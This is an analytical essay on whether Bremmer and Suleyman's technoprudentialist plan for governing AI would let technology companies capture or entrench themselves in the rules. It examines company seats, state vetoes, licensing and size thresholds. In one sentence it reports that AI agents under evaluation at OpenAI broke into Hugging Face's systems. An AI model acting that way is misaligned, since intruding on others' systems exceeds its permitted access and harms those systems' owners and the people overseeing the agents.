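# The regulatory capture objection to Bremmer and Suleyman's technoprudentialism

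## The essay's proposal and the place it gives technology companies

Technoprudentialism is a proposal for governing artificial intelligence roughly as governments and international bodies govern global finance. The political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman set it out in *The AI Power Paradox*, an essay published in *Foreign Affairs* on 16 August 2023. They want new international institutions to identify and reduce the risks AI poses to global stability without stifling innovation, and they want the companies that build AI to help make the rules. The regulatory capture objection is that these companies would shape the rules to serve their own interests and protect their place in the market. Few published critics have addressed the essay by name. Most who raise the objection write about the influence of technology companies in general.

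According to the essay's author notes, in August 2023 Bremmer headed Eurasia Group, a political-risk consultancy he had founded, and Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, ran the start-up Inflection AI. A month earlier, Inflection and six other developers had signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Bremmer and Suleyman mention the pledge in the essay and call such promises "no substitute for legally binding national and international regulation".

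Suleyman, who ran a start-up in 2023, now works for a far larger company. In March 2024 Microsoft put him in charge of a new organisation, Microsoft AI, which is responsible for its Copilot assistant and other consumer AI products (Microsoft, 2024). He still held the post in November 2026, when Landymore (2026), in *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights*, reported his views on the legal standing of AI systems. He also leads Microsoft's model development. In an interview with Herrera (2026), *Microsoft AI chief*, he urged the top laboratories to coordinate on safety, by which he meant telling "responsible third parties" how capable their models are. His move to Microsoft is a good reason to read the proposal's terms closely, though it does not make the proposal wrong.

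### The power paradox and the model of finance

The paradox of the title is that AI creates hard problems for policymakers and improves so quickly that they become harder to solve over time. Bremmer and Suleyman point out that the computation used to train the most powerful models had grown tenfold every year for a decade, while the European Union had taken ten years or more to bring in its main laws on older digital technologies.

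Bremmer and Suleyman are concerned about who controls AI as well as how fast it develops. Outside China, they argue, a handful of companies decide what AI models can do and who may use them, and these companies guard their algorithms and computing power so closely that nobody else understands the systems well. They acknowledge that smaller developers might one day overtake the leaders, but they expect technologists rather than officials to make the important decisions in either case, at least for some years.

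Bremmer had already named this condition in *Big Tech's big challenge to the global order* (2021), which introduced the term "technopolar" for a world in which large technology companies are themselves geopolitical actors, with power of a kind once reserved for states. *Technopolarity* (2023), a briefing sheet that his consultancy, Eurasia Group, issued alongside the essay, traces that power to the companies' control of digital space and their ownership of infrastructure that economies now depend on, such as cloud services and payment systems. Its examples include Microsoft.

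Bremmer and Suleyman model their proposal on macroprudential regulation, which aims to keep the whole financial system stable, not only each bank. A supervisor who examines banks one at a time may find each of them sound but miss that they all hold the same assets and would all have to sell in the same panic. Bremmer and Suleyman cite three institutions that watch for such dangers: the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors risks to the financial system and coordinates the authorities that respond. These bodies try to contain systemic risk without sacrificing economic growth. Technoprudentialism would give comparable bodies the same task for AI, with the aim of geopolitical rather than financial stability.

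The analogy also has political appeal. In *The AI power paradox*, a video released the day after the essay, Bremmer (2023) observed that Americans, Chinese and Europeans keep working together in the financial institutions despite their quarrels, because a collapse would be too damaging for all of them. Another Eurasia Group sheet, *Technoprudentialism* (2023), adds that macroprudential governance "brings together regulators and private actors". The case for giving companies a seat draws some of its appeal from this description, which is generous, since the arrangement's central body consists of public authorities by the essay's own account.

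### Five principles and three regimes

Bremmer and Suleyman want AI governance to follow five principles. It should be precautionary, acting before harms occur and requiring developers and owners to prove that a system is safe above some reasonable threshold. It should be agile enough to change course as the technology changes. It should be inclusive, inviting everyone whose cooperation regulation needs in practice. It should be "impermeable", or without gaps, because one dangerous model released anywhere could do harm everywhere. The rules must therefore reach every country and the whole supply chain, from chips to end users; joining should be easy, and members who leave should be worse off. Last, governance should be targeted, with different tools for different risks and regulators who can inspect the key models directly.

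On these principles they would build at least three regimes, which have fared very differently since.

Bremmer and Suleyman proposed a global scientific panel to establish the facts and advise governments, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. This is the part of their plan that now exists in roughly the form they described. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. They write annual reports that may inform policy but not prescribe it, and military uses of AI are outside their remit. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and no more than two members may share an affiliation. Employees of the UN system may not serve, but the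 resolution does not bar employees of AI companies. It also encourages the private sector, among other donors, to support the panel with contributions that the UN makes public.

The panel presented its first report in July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, deliberately made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise its evidence. The panel's first thematic brief followed in September, on an incident in which AI agents being evaluated at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The UN neither reviews nor approves the panel's findings, according to the press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (UN Scientific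 Panel on AI, 2026).

Bremmer and Suleyman's plan for the United States and China borrows from arms control. The two governments would look for common ground, accept guardrails that a third party proposes and polices, and apply arms control's monitoring and verification methods to advanced chips and data centres. As of August 2026, however, they were building rival structures. Tanner and colleagues describe a World AI Cooperation Organization under Chinese leadership and an American initiative, Pax Silica, to secure supply chains for chips and AI. They report that 29 countries, none of them Western, had signed the Chinese-led organisation's founding agreement. They also summarise a closed discussion in July, where experts thought that distrust between the two powers was holding back cooperation on governance.

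Of the essay's proposed regimes, the Geotechnology Stability Board matters most for the capture objection. Modeled on the FSB and intended for AI crises, it would pool expertise, assess weak points and coordinate national authorities when something went wrong. It would have authority over dangerous, openly released models and would stop companies from shopping for the most lenient jurisdiction. It would deal directly with the largest technology companies, which the essay compares to systemically important banks. Tanner and colleagues' survey of the summer's diplomacy includes no institution with this job. The nearest in membership is the AI for Good Global Commission, launched in July 2026, in which heads of state sit with executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and other firms. Its declared priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline, rather than crisis response.

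By contrast, companies now routinely attend summits. In June 2026 the leaders of the G7 countries discussed regulation over a working lunch with executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and others. The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, drew delegations from 163 countries and more than 1,000 other organisations, including industry, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. A second session will follow in New York in May 2027. The dialogue is a place for discussion and produces a summary by the co-chairs, so the companies that attended were not writing rules. Even so, McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, argues that the UN's drive to spread AI through private investment risks reinforcing the dominance of the biggest firms. McNeil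 is criticising the UN's programme, not Bremmer and Suleyman's essay.

### What companies would get

The essay is fairly exact about the status of companies but vague about procedure. It argues that rules made without the people who control the technology would fail, so companies should be "parties to international summits and signatories to any agreements on AI". As signatories, they would be bound by the agreements they had helped to write. They would not have the rights and privileges of states, which act on behalf of citizens. Governments alone would decide some matters, and states would always keep "final veto power over policy decisions". Scientists, ethicists, trade unions and civil society organisations would also have seats. Rule-making in which companies, civil society and experts take part alongside governments is usually called multistakeholder governance.

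Bremmer and Suleyman do not list the matters they would reserve for governments, or explain who would choose the companies or how the veto would work. If any single state could veto a rule, one government could block a rule it thought favoured industry too much, but this power might also paralyse the system. If blocking a rule took a majority of states, companies would need only enough friendly governments to prevent a majority against it. Either kind of veto could stop bad rules, but it would not help pass good rules that companies had persuaded governments not to propose.

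Bremmer and Suleyman address capture in one sentence. They write that governments must "guard against regulatory capture" so that technology companies do not use their political influence to "advance their interests at the expense of the public good". They name no mechanism for doing this, such as a conflict-of-interest rule or a limit on staff moving between companies and regulators. Two of their other demands might help. Regulators with direct access to core technologies would depend less on what companies chose to tell them, and putting the burden of proof on developers would make it harder for a company to benefit from what regulators do not know. But Bremmer and Suleyman propose these measures to make regulation well informed and precautionary, and do not connect them with capture.

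Two months later, they were more specific about a body with no power to regulate. In *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*, Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023) asked for a scientific panel free of commercial bias, with its own stable funding base and no regulatory or policymaking authority. The signatories also included Bremmer and the Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei. Suleyman and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt (2023) gave the reason for that last condition in a newspaper article the same month, *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*. They argued that a panel which stays out of primary research and policy proposals can avoid the conflicts of interest "that inevitably come with a more active role". The Geotechnology Stability Board would have a much more active role than any scientific panel, so by Suleyman's own reasoning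 it should be expected to face conflicts of interest. The essay offers only its general warning about them.

The companion texts describe the companies' role differently, mostly in terms more favourable to them. In the video Bremmer says that having companies at the table "doesn't mean tech companies get equal votes", which rules out parity with governments but leaves open whether companies would vote at all. He also describes the stability board as a group of "both national and technology actors". The essay is more cautious. Its board engages with companies, but the essay never describes them as members. Eurasia Group's *3 Governance Regimes for AI* (2023) goes further on arms control. It proposes that the largest American and Chinese technology companies help establish the monitoring regime, which would presumably cover their own chips and data centres. In Eurasia Group's *5 Principles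 for AI Governance* (2023), the inclusive principle applies "most importantly" to technology companies. Neither the video nor these sheets warn about capture.

Bremmer and Suleyman restated their principles in *Building Blocks for AI Governance* (December 2023), an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine. The article repeats the call for governments to make companies parties to international agreements, but omits both the warning about capture and the state veto. Bremmer and Suleyman do concede that those who will control AI have "little incentive to self-regulate", which is equally a reason for binding rules and a reason to worry about who drafts them. A three-page article has to leave things out, but someone who read only this version would not learn that the proposal had attached conditions to the companies' role.

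Bremmer later took a darker view of the companies. In *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, a 2025 review of the technopolar idea, he wrote that some technology leaders had gone from wanting to escape the state to trying to capture it, and that they were now shaping public policy and "writing their own rules". His chief example was Elon Musk. The piece is about American politics and does not revisit the 2023 essay's proposal, but it describes a danger that the essay had mentioned in one sentence.

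### Capture and entrenchment

The modern theory of capture goes back to the economist George Stigler. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), he argued that industries often seek regulation, and that as a rule it works mainly for their benefit. A government can give an industry things it cannot get for itself, such as subsidies, fixed prices or barriers against new competitors, so industries with enough political power will try to obtain them.

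Regulatory capture here means a policy outcome that serves the regulated industry against the public interest and results from that industry's influence. Both conditions are necessary, because companies sometimes ask for rules that are good for everyone, and legislators can write bad rules without being lobbied. A critic alleging capture therefore has to identify the harm and trace it to the companies. Showing that companies attended a meeting, or even that they got what they wanted from it, is not enough. Bremmer and Suleyman's own sentence on capture fits this definition, since it includes both the companies' influence and the harm to the public.

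Entrenchment is the protection of established firms from competitors, here through rules that newcomers find harder to meet. A safety test that costs every developer the same amount is a minor expense for Microsoft but could ruin a company of five people. Entrenchment often accompanies capture, and Stigler's list of favours included barriers to entry, but either can occur without the other. Officials who have never spoken to a company may entrench large firms by writing a strict rule that only those firms can afford to follow. Companies may also persuade a regulator to adopt rules so weak that newcomers benefit as much as anyone.

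The objection to technoprudentialism takes two forms, which need different evidence. The first is that companies would use their place in rule-making to shape the rules, leaving the public with less protection than governments would otherwise have given it. The second is that the rules, however strict and whoever wrote them, would shut out rivals and make today's leading companies harder to displace.

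## Whether a seat at the table lets companies shape the rules in their favour

The argument that companies would bend the rules from the inside has four premises:

- Regulators depend on AI companies for knowledge of the systems they want to regulate.
- The companies' interests differ from the public's.
- A seat at the drafting stage turns the regulators' dependence into influence over the rules.
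- The safeguards in Bremmer and Suleyman's essay do not prevent this.

Bremmer and Suleyman agree with their critics that regulators depend on the companies and that the companies' interests differ from the public's, and they base their proposal on these facts. The two sides disagree about how much a seat at the table would add to the power companies already have, and whether the essay's safeguards would contain that power.

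### Dependence and divergent interests

In *The AI power paradox*, Bremmer and Suleyman write that the leading companies "alone understand (most of) what they are creating", while governments "neither understand nor control AI". According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power*, American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research and development in the 2025 fiscal year. The comparison leaves out military research, and private investment pays for much besides research, but it suggests that companies are doing most of the learning about AI.

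Regulators' dependence on AI companies has limits. A few weeks after the essay came out, Bremmer and Suleyman discussed it at a meeting in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Series on Emerging Technology, U.S. Foreign Policy, and World Order*. Helen Toner, a policy researcher on the panel, pointed out that nobody can look inside a large model and see in detail how it works, which presumably includes the people who built it. She also wanted existing agencies to handle AI in their own fields, and gave the example of the US aviation regulator, which already has the expertise to judge AI in aircraft. Erman and Furendal, in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, are even warier of claims that regulators need companies. They describe a narrative in which AI is so complex, and politics so cumbersome, that elected officials would do more harm than good by regulating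 alone. If they are right, companies can gain from exaggerating how much regulators need them.

Bremmer's GZERO Media column about the essay, *Can we govern AI before it's too late?*, concedes that developers have little incentive to regulate themselves, and he and Suleyman conceded this again that December. In an episode of Emerson Collective's podcast *Technically Optimistic* recorded before the essay appeared, Bremmer told the host, Raffi Krikorian, that the people who run technology companies have values much like anyone else's. But they devote almost all their effort to staying ahead of competitors who would crush them, he said, which leaves them no time to work out how they should be regulated. He wanted regulators to be "like arbiters" who make companies pay for the harm they cause. This ideal fits awkwardly with an agreement that companies help to write and then sign, since an arbiter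 is not normally one of the contestants.

Company and public interests sometimes overlap. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Suleyman said that none of the big developers wanted their models to make it easier to engineer a virus or a cyberattack, and there is little reason to doubt him, since a company gains nothing from a customer's bioweapon. As an example of diverging interests, Bremmer gave the business models of many companies investing in AI, which he thought damaged weaker democracies as an "unfortunate incidental consequence". The risk of capture therefore probably varies with the subject and is greatest where a rule would reduce the companies' revenue.

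### From knowledge to influence

Whoever drafts a rule chooses its definitions and thresholds, and decides which risks it covers, before anyone votes on it. Bremmer told the Council on Foreign Relations how this works in the United States, where he considered regulation "heavily influenced by the private sector". Officials bring the companies in and ask, "What do we not understand?" The companies explain and recommend, and the officials come back and ask for more. He said the Europeans preferred to regulate without the corporations, and he declined to predict which approach would turn out better.

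In the American version, the rules can favour the companies even if nobody acts in bad faith. Officials start from the companies' list of problems, and a risk missing from that list gets into the rules only if somebody else knows enough to raise it. Bremmer also suspected deliberate steering. He told the meeting that many of those who warned about robots taking over the world were directing attention away from things they did not want regulated. Toner replied that some of these warnings were sincere.

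This reasoning shows that a seat gives companies an opportunity to shape the rules in their favour, but not how often they would take it. The opportunity worried One World Trust, one of the few organisations that responded directly to the essay. Its paper *Beyond the Paradox*, written before the AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, names regulatory capture as a problem with the essay's inclusive principle and warns that participation could give technology companies "undue influence". It asks for a detailed plan to protect the proposed bodies from improper pressure from companies or governments. One World Trust considers the design unfinished, but otherwise embraces the essay's principles and thinks all three regimes deserve serious consideration.

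Krikorian put the matter to Bremmer more bluntly in their second conversation. *Ian Bremmer's plan for global AI governance* (2023), Emerson Collective's page for it, lists among its questions whether it is appropriate to involve companies so deeply in their own regulation, and "How will this global framework prevent regulatory capture?" Bremmer and Suleyman offer several possible answers in their essay and public appearances.

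### Whether the rules need the companies' signature

Bremmer and Suleyman's main defence is that companies have to be included. They write that any structure that leaves out "the real agents of AI power" is "doomed to fail". In PBS's *Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman on the Race to Regulate AI* (2023), an interview dated the same day as the essay, Bremmer called leaving AI governance to governments alone "a road to ruin".

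Regulators need the companies' information and compliance, but they do not necessarily need the companies as parties to the agreement. Governments routinely get both from firms by law, and the essay proposes a way to do so for AI through an audit system with direct access to the core technology. Suleyman described something similar on PBS, an international panel that could examine the laboratories ("probe them and test them, audit them") and share the weaknesses it found. Such a panel would need access to the companies, but not their help in writing its mandate. The essay complains about the slowness of the European laws, but it also cites them as proof that governments can regulate digital companies once they find the political will.

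Audits would not remove the dependence entirely. An auditor has to know what to look for, and the people most likely to know work for the companies, which is a good argument for consulting them. Senator Michael Bennet described one way to do this in the earlier *Technically Optimistic* episode. His proposed commission on digital platforms would have its own expert staff and an advisory council drawn partly from industry. Bennet wanted the industry's knowledge but was wary of capture by the large platforms. Under his plan, companies would advise the commission but not make its decisions.

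Bremmer did not seem sure that companies had to sign. On PBS he described a "hybrid model" of companies and governments and added, "I don't know if that means as treaty signatories". A company's signature might be useful if its home government refused to join an agreement, because the company could still bind itself, but Bremmer and Suleyman do not make this argument. Their arguments support compulsory access and regular consultation, but do not show that companies must be parties.

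### The state veto

The essay's strongest safeguard is that states keep the final veto. But states would apply that veto to a finished draft, and the objection is that companies could shape the rules while they are being drafted.

Suppose the strictness of a safety rule is rated from 0 (no rule) to 10. A government wants 8 and the companies want 3. If the draft sets it at 3 and the only alternative is no agreement, the government will accept the draft, since 3 is closer to 8 than 0 is. The companies then get the rule they wanted even though the government had a veto. A right to amend the draft would change the outcome, provided the government employed people who could write a workable rule at 8.

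Governments would also help draft the rules in Bremmer and Suleyman's scheme, so companies would not control the draft alone. How far the example applies depends on who writes the text and how well the officials understand the subject. Poorer countries would be at the greatest disadvantage. A government with no specialists can reject a rule but will struggle to judge whether it should. One World Trust observes that international bodies have sometimes favoured the larger economies, and it wants to raise AI expertise in all countries as well as settle voting power.

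### Whether other voices would keep companies honest

Companies would take part alongside civil society, and Bremmer and Suleyman hope that involving developers from the outset will create "a more collaborative culture" and reduce the need for adversarial regulation later. The best theoretical support for combining civil society participation with industry collaboration predates the AI debate and includes a warning about collaboration.

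Ayres and Braithwaite (1991) argue in *Tripartism* that the conditions that let a regulator and a firm learn to cooperate, such as repeated dealings and room for discretion, also let the firm capture the regulator. The usual remedies for capture, such as rotating staff and limiting discretion, also damage cooperation. They propose adding a public-interest group as a third player, with full access to the process, so that the regulator and the firm cannot quietly strike a bad bargain. They compare part of the idea to the *qui tam* suit, in which a private citizen brings a prosecution on the public's behalf.

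Ayres and Braithwaite model enforcement as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating a cooperative partner, but both do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate. A captured agency gives some weight, α, to the firm's payoff and 1 − α to its own. A higher α helps when the firm complies, because the agency is less tempted to be harsh, but does harm when the firm cheats, because the agency is less willing to punish it. Because of this trade-off, they conclude, to their own surprise, that some capture is desirable.

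In the usual textbook payoffs, each side gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who cheats a cooperative partner gets 5 and the partner gets 0. The agency then gains 2 − 5α from being harsh to a compliant firm and 1 − 5α from punishing a cheat. Once α passes 0.2, the agency has no reason to punish cheating, but it is still tempted to be harsh to compliant firms until α reaches 0.4. With these payoffs, the harm from capture therefore comes before the benefit. Something else has to deter the agency from being lenient towards cheats. Ayres and Braithwaite point to social disapproval, which could come from a well-informed public-interest group.

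Ayres and Braithwaite call their case "purely theoretical", and their game models the enforcement of rules, whereas the essay would give companies a seat mainly to help write them. They also recognise that somebody must choose the group. They discuss having political parties name their choice in their election platforms, or giving citizens vouchers to assign to groups they trust. Neither method has an obvious equivalent in a global body with no electorate. Groups also need money to take part. In the early 1980s Australia's federation of consumer organisations, where one of the two worked, could afford to sit on only about 50 standards committees at a time, and relied on the threat of turning up to the others. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ayres and Braithwaite add that governments should never delegate regulation unconditionally, and should be visibly ready to step in with tougher measures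 if the delegation fails.

The essay's example of a plural forum is the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that large technology companies founded in 2016. By October 2020 it had more than 100 members, over half of them nonprofit, civic or human rights groups, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020). Despite this civil society majority, the digital rights organisation Access Now resigned on 13 October after about a year, complaining in its letter of "an increasingly smaller role for civil society". It said it had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically.

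Access Now also left because it wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance, and it saw no prospect of the Partnership's members agreeing. Some of its frustration came from losing an argument, and it was one member among more than a hundred. The Partnership was not a regulator, so the episode cannot be a case of regulatory capture. It does count against the assumption that including many civil society groups gives them power over the companies. Ayres and Braithwaite's third player gets its power from what it can do when the other two misbehave, but all Access Now could do was resign. Bremmer and Suleyman recommended the Partnership as a model three years later without mentioning the resignation.

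Civil society may not get seats in any case. Before the Bletchley summit, trade unions and rights groups complained in Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak* that the organisers had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI while a few corporations sought to shape the rules. They were criticising the summit rather than Bremmer and Suleyman's essay.

### Urgency and lobbying

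When Bremmer defended the hybrid model to the Council on Foreign Relations, he said, "I'm not super comfortable with that." He would have preferred something else given ten years to get it right and a more stable American government, but he thought the matter too urgent to wait.

This reply concedes much to the objection. A government too unstable to regulate alone will also be weak in negotiations with companies, so the instability that makes Bremmer want a hybrid also makes capture more likely. Urgency would justify a temporary arrangement better than a permanent one, yet the essay sets no date for reviewing the companies' status. At the same meeting, Suleyman tentatively suggested responding to the shortage of time by going "a little slower" over the next five years and making developers demonstrate that their systems cause no harm. If a company must prove safety before release, delay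 hurts the company more than the public, and the regulator has less reason to accept whatever draft rules are ready.

Marc Rotenberg, of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, questioned from the audience whether governments were starting as late as the essay implied. He had written a response for the next issue of *Foreign Affairs*, and he was disappointed that Bremmer and Suleyman had not acknowledged almost a decade of work on AI governance at the G7, the G20 and the OECD. Bremmer answered that he knew of this work, but that national leaders had not treated AI as a priority until it began to affect everything else they cared about. Rotenberg was not objecting to capture, but his point is relevant to it, because governments that have prepared for years have less need to rely on companies.

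A defender of the essay could add that companies will lobby whether or not they have a seat. Erman and Furendal note that OpenAI lobbied legislators over the European Union's AI Act and that its chief executive met American lawmakers and several European leaders in private. A formal seat, unlike a private meeting, at least lets outsiders see who is asking for what. This argument has some force, but it depends on rules that the essay does not propose, such as publishing each company's submissions and the successive drafts. Companies with a seat could also keep meeting officials in private, and unless those meetings had to be disclosed, the public would see only the formal lobbying.

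### Authority, and the capture of the state itself

Erman and Furendal, who do not discuss Bremmer and Suleyman's essay, mainly argue that companies lack the right kind of authority to make global AI governance more democratic. The argument would stand even if every company at the table behaved well. To decide on other people's behalf, an organisation needs their authorisation, either directly, as when voters elect a parliament, or by delegation from a body they elected. Technology companies have expertise and market power, but nobody has authorised them, and in a regulatory process they "do not represent anyone but themselves".

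States sometimes delegate authority to private bodies. The Geneva Conventions, for example, give the International Committee of the Red Cross a mandate to monitor humanitarian law. Erman and Furendal say such mandates typically go to civil society organisations with a recognised moral purpose, and they think companies are unlikely to receive one. They accept that companies could still support democratic values such as transparency, but treat regulatory capture as the worst outcome of involving them. Bremmer and Suleyman partly agree, admitting that companies may have no democratic legitimacy. They justify giving companies a seat at the table by its results, which makes the lack of protection against capture a more serious problem for their case.

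Bremmer later warned in *The Technopolar Paradox*, a 2025 essay for *Foreign Affairs*, that some technology leaders are trying to capture the state, which raises a difficulty for the state's side of the bargain. He thought they had turned to the state partly because frontier technologies cannot grow without its support. He warned of a fusion of technology and the state in which public institutions serve a narrow technology elite. He named Microsoft, where Suleyman now works, among the "national champions" profiting from close ties to the American government, but he did not accuse it of trying to take over the state. Elon Musk, by contrast, had spent nearly $300 million helping Donald Trump return to office and then received sweeping authority over the federal government.

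Musk did not need a seat at an international summit for any of this. Excluding companies from drafting AI agreements would not have blocked this route to influence, and to that extent Bremmer's account supports those who say companies will gain influence anyway. But the 2023 proposal relies on states to guard against capture and veto bad rules. Where a company's allies run the government, they control its veto and can block a strict rule as easily as a weak one.

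## Whether the rules would protect large firms from smaller rivals

Safety rules that keep small AI developers out of the market may still leave the public better off. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, compares AI with the restaurant trade. Big chains can probably follow food safety and labour rules more easily than family restaurants can, but diners are better off with the rules, and San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. Competition may not survive as well in AI, because training a leading model costs far more than opening a restaurant.

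Captured rules may be weak and shut nobody out, but critics often use "regulatory capture" to mean entrenchment as well. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. According to Kahn, Sacks meant that Anthropic was using fear to obtain rules that only it could easily follow, which would eliminate start-ups and open-source competitors. This accuses Anthropic of entrenching itself through lobbying. To prove capture as well, Sacks would have to show that the public lost more from the rules than it gained in safety.

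### Gurley's charge

The venture capitalist Bill Gurley made the same charge in September 2023, a month after Bremmer and Suleyman's essay appeared, though he was not replying to it. Mollman (2023) reports in *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI* that he had the audience at a Los Angeles conference shout "Regulation is the friend of the incumbent!" He was criticizing OpenAI and the other leading AI companies.

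Gurley argued from the experience of his firm, Benchmark, which had invested in Tropos Networks. Many mayors hoped to use Tropos's technology for free city wi-fi. He said that lobbyists for Verizon and Comcast then pushed bills through the Pennsylvania legislature to protect those companies from such challengers, and that similar rules spread to other states. He thought AI's incumbents were now spreading "a negative open-source message" because open-source models were their biggest threat.

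The Tropos story shows that incumbents sometimes use legislation against a competitor. Gurley could not cite a comparable AI law, so his charge rested on a guess about the companies' motives. He also had a financial motive to make it, because venture investors make money when the start-ups they back displace established firms. The essay's provisions are better evidence of whether the rules would protect large firms than either side's motives are.

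### Provisions that would weigh more on newcomers

Bremmer and Suleyman want developers to prove that their systems are safe. Most of that work has to be done for each model, however many customers it has. It could include the measures described in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023): tests for dangerous capabilities, scrutiny by outside experts, and a lighter reassessment perhaps every three months after release. A developer with a thousand users might have to do nearly as much as one with a hundred million. One World Trust accepts this consequence and wants developers to carry the burden of proof "even if this raises entry barriers favouring Big Tech". That is a reasonable position if the dangers are serious, because a model that helps someone make a pathogen is just as dangerous when it comes from a small company.

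The essay also calls for licensing and product approval within a few years, which would add delays to firms' costs. A large company waiting for approval of a new model can keep selling its old one, while a newcomer may have nothing to sell. Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, admit that licensing could centralise power in the companies that hold licences, and they list capture as a separate risk. To limit the damage, they would reserve licensing for the most dangerous activities, consider subsidies for smaller developers, and give governments the power to stop abuses of market dominance. Bremmer and Suleyman's principle of targeted regulation would allow the first precaution, but they do not propose the other two.

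Oversight would also cover the whole supply chain. A company that owns its data centres, trains its own models and sells its own applications can collect most of the necessary records in-house, while a small developer would have to request them from its suppliers, some of which are also its competitors. Anderljung and colleagues, however, expect that dealing with risks early in the chain would help smaller companies build applications with confidence. Both effects are plausible, because a start-up that builds a product on someone else's model benefits when that model's developer has done the safety work, but one that trains a competing model has to do the work itself.

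The Geotechnology Stability Board's power to take down "extremely dangerous" models would mainly affect open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A developer's size matters less here than how it releases its models. Anderljung and colleagues recommend that developers keep the ability to withdraw a model quickly, for example by not open-sourcing it until doing so seems safe enough. A company that sells access through its own servers can withdraw a model, but no company can recall copies that others have already downloaded, however much it spends on compliance.

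The board would also need advice about which open models were dangerous, and many of the people best qualified to give it work for companies selling closed ones. These companies stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open models, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out. Their warnings can still be true, and Amodei is right that developers can no longer revoke access to a model or update its safeguards once they release the weights.

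### A fixed cost and a size threshold

Suppose that proving safety costs every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company that brings in $10 billion, but 40% for one that brings in $50 million, which would probably give up. If legislators then exempt every developer with revenue under $500 million, the small company pays nothing and the large one still pays $20 million, so the rule no longer protects the large company from the small one.

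The problem returns if the large company helps to set the threshold. If it persuades the drafters that a threshold of $500 million is reckless and $40 million is prudent, the small company again owes 40% of its revenue, while the large company's bill stays the same. The large company could argue entirely on safety grounds, and it might even be right, so outsiders would struggle to tell good advice from self-interest.

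How well an exemption protects small companies depends on what its threshold measures as well as where it is set. According to Kahn, Amodei replied to Sacks and other critics in August 2026 that many of the rules Anthropic favoured exempted companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or applied only to cutting-edge models. A revenue exemption can still cover a small company that builds a model good enough to challenge the leaders, while an exemption for less capable models would no longer apply.

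Large firms do not always push for rules that cover their smaller rivals. While California was writing SB 53, its 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, legislators raised the revenue threshold for the full set of duties from $100 million to $500 million. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 53* (2025), this was one of several changes meant to address opponents' concerns. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) wrote that Anthropic had supported the exemption for smaller firms to protect start-ups and had proposed an early version of it. Anthropic's revenue was then running at $7 billion a year, 14 times the threshold, so the exemption would not apply to Anthropic itself.

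But Amodei overstated the exemption. Under the bill, a developer below the revenue threshold that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations must still publish a shorter transparency report and report critical safety incidents to the state. SB 53 also mainly requires disclosure, which is much easier than proving safety to a regulator. Anthropic's support for the exemption is therefore only weak evidence of how a leading company would behave when negotiating a licence.

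Size thresholds would be a particular problem for technoprudentialism. Bremmer and Suleyman want rules without gaps, and exempting a company because it earns little would create one if its model were dangerous. Subsidies would avoid this by helping small companies meet the same standard as large ones. But a government would have to pay $19.9 million of the $50 million company's $20 million bill to bring its burden down to 0.2% of revenue. A government might be able to afford that for a handful of promising developers, but Bremmer and Suleyman do not discuss who would pay or who would choose the developers.

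### The start-up reply

Bremmer and Suleyman anticipate part of the objection in *The AI power paradox*, where they write that recognising some companies as systemically important "does not mean stifling start-ups or emerging innovators". They argue that "a single, direct line" from the global body to the largest companies would improve enforcement and crisis management, which would benefit "the whole ecosystem".

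In an emergency, a direct line between regulators and the largest developers could well help smaller companies too. If a widely used model malfunctioned, a regulator who could reach its developer within the hour would also help every small company that had built a product on it. Start-ups might be glad not to have such a line if regulators used it only to ask questions and give orders. But the largest companies could also use it to learn early what the board was planning and to argue for something else. The label "systemically important" would be a privilege for a large company if it brought only this access. Extra duties would make it a burden, but the essay does not specify any.

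The reply also treats start-ups as a single group. Amodei does the same when he defends Anthropic by writing that start-ups are among its most important customers and that damaging them would make no sense. That is a good reason to believe Anthropic wants its customers to prosper, but not much reason to believe it wants the same for start-ups that train competing models, which are the ones that a rule that entrenches large firms would stop. Bremmer and Suleyman could answer this point by saying what help a new model developer would get in meeting the burden of proof.

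### Whether open models would overtake the leaders anyway

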